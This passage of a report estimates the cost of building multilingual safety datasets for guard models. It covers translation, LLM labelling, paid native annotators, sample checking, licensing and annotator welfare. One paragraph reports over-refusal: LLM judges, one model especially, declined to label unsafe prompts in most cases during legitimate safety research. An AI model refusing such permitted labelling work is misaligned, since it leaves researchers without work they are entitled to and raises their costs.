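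Retrying failed translations adds to the cost. Of the team's 6,820 translations of conversations and jailbreak prompts, 978 failed the format checks, and a first round of retries with GPT-4o fixed only 40% of those. If WildGuardMix had the same failure rate and each round fixed 40% of the remaining failures, retries would add about $220.

Dedicated translation services usually charge by the character. Google's standard rate is $20 per million characters (Google Cloud, *Cloud Translation pricing*), Amazon's is $15 (AWS, *Amazon Translate pricing*), and Microsoft's is $10, according to a cost guide (Turbo360, *AI Translator*). A DeepL plan on AWS's marketplace costs $312 a year for 12 million characters, or $26 per million. The table is based on the assumptions that a row averages 1,000 characters and that DeepL's rate would hold for a larger order.

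| Translator | Price | Cost of 86,759 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.02 cents per item | $20 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.42 cents per item | $360 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.62 cents per item | $540 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 cents per item | $610 |
| Microsoft | $10 per million characters | $870 |
| Amazon | $15 per million characters | $1,300 |
| Google | $20 per million characters | $1,740 |
| DeepL | $26 per million characters | $2,260 |

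The last four figures double if the average row has 2,000 characters and halve if it has 500. The first four would also change with length, because they assume that WildGuardMix's rows are about as long as Al Sahili and colleagues' items. For $360, Google would translate only about 210 characters per row, or two or three sentences. The cheapest model may not be worth the savings, since only 84% of its trial translations passed the format checks, compared with 97% for GPT-5-mini.

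Translation time is rarely a problem. GPT-5-mini took a median of 10.9 seconds per item, so translating the rows would take about 11 days one at a time, or about 13 hours with 20 requests running at once. Developers who run an open translation model, as PolyGuard did, pay for computing time instead of a fee per character.

### Generating and labelling with models

Generating a row should cost about as much as translating one, because the model writes a similar amount of text. Checking the row costs much more than generating it. *SEA-Guard* uses ten reasoning passes to check each of a prompt's label, country, topic and use, for a total of 40, and another ten to label a response.

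A synthetic dataset with WildGuardMix's mix of 48,783 prompt-only rows and 37,976 rows with responses would need:

48,783 × 40 + 37,976 × 50 ≈ 3.85 million passes

GPT-5-mini's cost in the translation trial worked out to about $2.06 per million output tokens, including input. At that rate, the checks would cost about $1,600 if each pass writes 200 tokens, $4,000 if it writes 500, and $7,900 if it writes 1,000. Running an open model, as SEA-Guard's team did, could be cheaper for a developer who already has the hardware.

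The estimate covers only the rows the developer keeps. If half of the generated prompts failed the checks, the cost could nearly double. About two-thirds of the passes check the country, topic and use rather than the safety label, so reducing those would save the most. Using five passes instead of ten for every check would halve the cost. In SEA-Guard's own test, that change lowered the labelling method's accuracy by only 0.7 points.

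Refusals can make a model much more expensive than its price suggests. Azime and colleagues tried three models as judges of chatbots' answers to AfriGuard's prompts. For unsafe prompts, Claude Fable 5 returned no judgement in 63% of English cases and 71% of African-language cases. The figures were 5% and 36% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 0.1% in both for GPT-5.6 Sol. The team retried each blocked judgement up to three times and eventually stopped using Claude because of the cost. Developers should therefore test a labelling model on harmful text in the target language before comparing prices.

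### Paying native speakers to label or write

The cost of native labelling is:

rows × annotators per row × hourly wage / judgements per hour

SEA-Guard paid its reviewers $18 an hour. At that rate, labelling 86,759 rows would cost about $78,000 if three people label each row and each makes 60 judgements an hour. That speed is an assumption, and it is probably too high for long responses or rows that need several labels.

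Published wages and working speeds show how much the cost estimate can change. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, paid $12 an hour. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) gives a rate of $25 for professional annotators who marked false statements in model output. Validating one question took four minutes for *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark of expert-level questions with images. Annotators for *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments about gender, earned about $4.40 a day in India, $8.60 in Nigeria and $10.47 to $13.92 in Kenya. Each row of the table changes one assumption.

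| Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|
| $18 an hour, 60 judgements an hour, three annotators | $78,000 |
| $25 an hour | $108,000 |
| $12 an hour | $52,000 |
| One annotator per row | $26,000 |
| 15 judgements an hour | $312,000 |
| $8.60 for an eight-hour day | $4,700 |
| $4.40 for an eight-hour day | $2,400 |

At the lowest wages, native labelling would cost little more than some translation services. But it is hard to defend a budget that depends on paying people 55 cents an hour to read abuse. Wages also differ so much between countries that one project's total cost is a poor guide to another's unless the wage is known.

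Wages for labelling are only part of the cost. AfriGuard's 30 annotators worked with ten language coordinators, three meta-annotators and two administrative assistants, or one other person for every two annotators. If a developer needed the same ratio and everyone worked similar hours for similar pay, the $78,000 would become $117,000. Tasawong and colleagues also gave applicants a trial of ten samples and paid those who failed it.

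Writing the prompts would cost even more. If a native speaker needs five minutes to think of a prompt, write it and record its category, 86,759 prompts would take about 7,200 hours and cost about $130,000 at $18 an hour. Writing responses would add to that.

A native dataset doesn't need to match WildGuardMix's size, however. At the same rates, writing 900 prompts, about as many as Aya Red-teaming has per language, would cost $1,350. Having one person label 6,487 texts, as many as the checked Polish training set contains, would cost about $1,950. A small native dataset can therefore be cheaper than translating WildGuardMix with DeepL, although it covers far fewer harms.

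The work also takes longer than translation. Labelling every row three times requires about 4,300 hours, or 11 weeks for ten people working 40 hours a week. Few people should read harmful text for that long each week. Even *MPR-GUI* (2025), a software-use benchmark with no offensive material, limited annotators to one or two hours a day to protect their wellbeing and keep the data accurate. At two hours a day, five days a week, the same ten people would need 43 weeks. Hiring more people would shorten this, but speakers of some languages are hard to find. Tasawong and colleagues hired 15 Thai speakers but only three Filipino speakers.

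### Generating widely and checking a sample

A cheaper design is to generate or translate the whole dataset and pay native speakers to check a random sample. If a share p of the sampled labels is wrong and the sample has n texts, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

SEA-Guard's reviewers found that about 8% of its labels were wrong. The table shows the margin of error if the true error rate is 8% and if it is 50%, the worst case. It also shows the cost of having three people check each text under the assumptions above.

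| Texts checked | Margin at 8% | Worst-case margin | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.3 points | ±9.8 points | $90 |
| 400 | ±2.7 points | ±4.9 points | $360 |
| 1,000 | ±1.7 points | ±3.1 points | $900 |
| 2,000 | ±1.2 points | ±2.2 points | $1,800 |

Checking a sample of 100 texts is enough to detect a very high rate of wrong labels. *When Models Lie, We Learn* checked its automatic labels with a worst-case margin of 9.8 points. But a sample of 100 can't reliably distinguish an error rate of 8% from one of 4% or 12%. With 400 texts, a developer can tell a dataset with 8% wrong labels from one with 3% or 13%, which is probably enough to decide whether to use it. These sample sizes work for a dataset of 80,000 or 800,000 rows, because the margin depends on the number of texts checked rather than their share of the dataset.

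The margin applies only to the average. If 400 texts are spread evenly over WildGuardMix's 13 kinds of harm, each kind gets about 31, and its margin is roughly ten points even at an error rate of 8%. A developer worried about one category, such as slurs, should draw a separate sample from it.

Checking more texts is usually better than asking more people about each one. *BabelSafe* had ten annotators judge each text, but sampled only 20 texts per language from each of four types of data. On average, 81.6% of the annotators' judgements matched the dataset's labels, but the figure for a single language and type could be off by as much as 17 points. With three annotators per text, the same 200 judgements would have covered 66 texts and reduced that margin to about nine points. Ten annotators do give a better picture of how much people disagree, so the choice makes sense if that was the aim.

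Checking a sample lets the developer estimate how many labels are wrong, but not find them all. If 80 of 1,000 checked labels are wrong, the full 86,759 rows probably contain between 5,500 and 8,400 wrong labels, and the reviewers have corrected only 80. The developer can use those 80 mistakes to improve the generator or write a filter, then draw a new sample to see whether the error rate has fallen.

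Even with two rounds of 1,000 texts, the reviewers would cost $1,800. Automatic checks would add about $4,000 and generation a few hundred dollars, bringing the total to around $6,000, less than a tenth of the cost of labelling every row by hand.

### Licences for model-made text and labels

A cheap label may be unusable in a commercial product. Joshi and colleagues write that PolyGuard's reliance on GPT-4o labels could make it difficult to use commercially, and elsewhere they make the much stronger claim that its dataset is "non-commercially usable". They work for NVIDIA, which offers CultureGuard as a commercially usable alternative, so they have a stake in whether PolyGuard can be used commercially. A restriction on a model's output also applies less clearly to a one-word label than to a paragraph the model wrote.

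The same concern could apply to GPT-5-mini, the cheapest good translator in the estimate above, because it is also an OpenAI model. NVIDIA's team used Google Cloud's translation service. For rows of 1,000 characters, Google would cost about $1,400 more per language than GPT-5-mini, a small expense if it avoids rebuilding the dataset after lawyers object.

However, avoiding GPT-4o completely is difficult. PolyGuard was one of the models in CultureGuard's jury, so GPT-4o's judgements may have indirectly influenced some of that dataset's labels. It is uncertain whether this matters legally, but a company that wants to be safe also needs to check which models were used to train its labelling models.

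Open licences also come with conditions. SEA-Guard's team planned to release its data and models under the Creative Commons licence CC BY-SA, which allows commercial use but requires anyone who shares an adapted version to use the same terms. A company could therefore have trouble distributing a dataset that combines this data with private data. Translated data is still subject to the licence of the English source. Al Sahili and colleagues note that conversations from real users also raise privacy questions.

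Native collection avoids restrictions on model output only if people write the texts as well as label them. Grok 3 generated AfriGuard's prompts, for example, so a company would still need to check xAI's terms. A contract with native writers can settle the rights to their work from the start.

### Exposure to harmful text

Reading abuse and threats for a living can harm people. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by moderators in the United States who said the job had damaged their mental health. Those moderators also saw violent images and videos, so text alone may affect annotators differently, but developers should still take the risk seriously.

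Azime and colleagues had a model write AfriGuard's prompts partly to reduce the annotators' direct and repeated exposure to harmful material. The annotators signed consent forms that warned of hate speech, sexual content and self-harm, among other subjects. They received safety training, extra time, optional breaks and access to support channels. The team paid them more than the average daily wage in their countries, though the paper doesn't give the rates. These measures seem sensible, but we can't tell from a list of them how the annotators fared.

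The design also leaves annotators exposed to a good deal of harmful text. Each had to read nearly 2,000 prompts, about half of them unsafe, as well as translations. They didn't have to read harmful chatbot answers, because the team had Grok 3 write only refusals to the unsafe prompts. But this means a guard model can't learn from the dataset what a harmful response looks like.

Checking only a sample reduces people's exposure to harmful text much further. Three people spend about 4,300 hours in total labeling all 86,759 rows, perhaps half of it on harmful texts, but only 50 hours checking 1,000 rows. Writing harmful prompts may be harder on people than reading them, because the writer has to imagine wanting to hurt someone. A developer could therefore ask people to write only the local slurs and threats that a model can't produce.

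SEA-Guard let its reviewers opt out if they found the material too uncomfortable. Reviewers can freely make that choice only if the developer has spare annotators and pays those who leave for the time they have already worked. If a team has only two or three speakers of a language, one departure can stop the project, which puts pressure on the others to stay.
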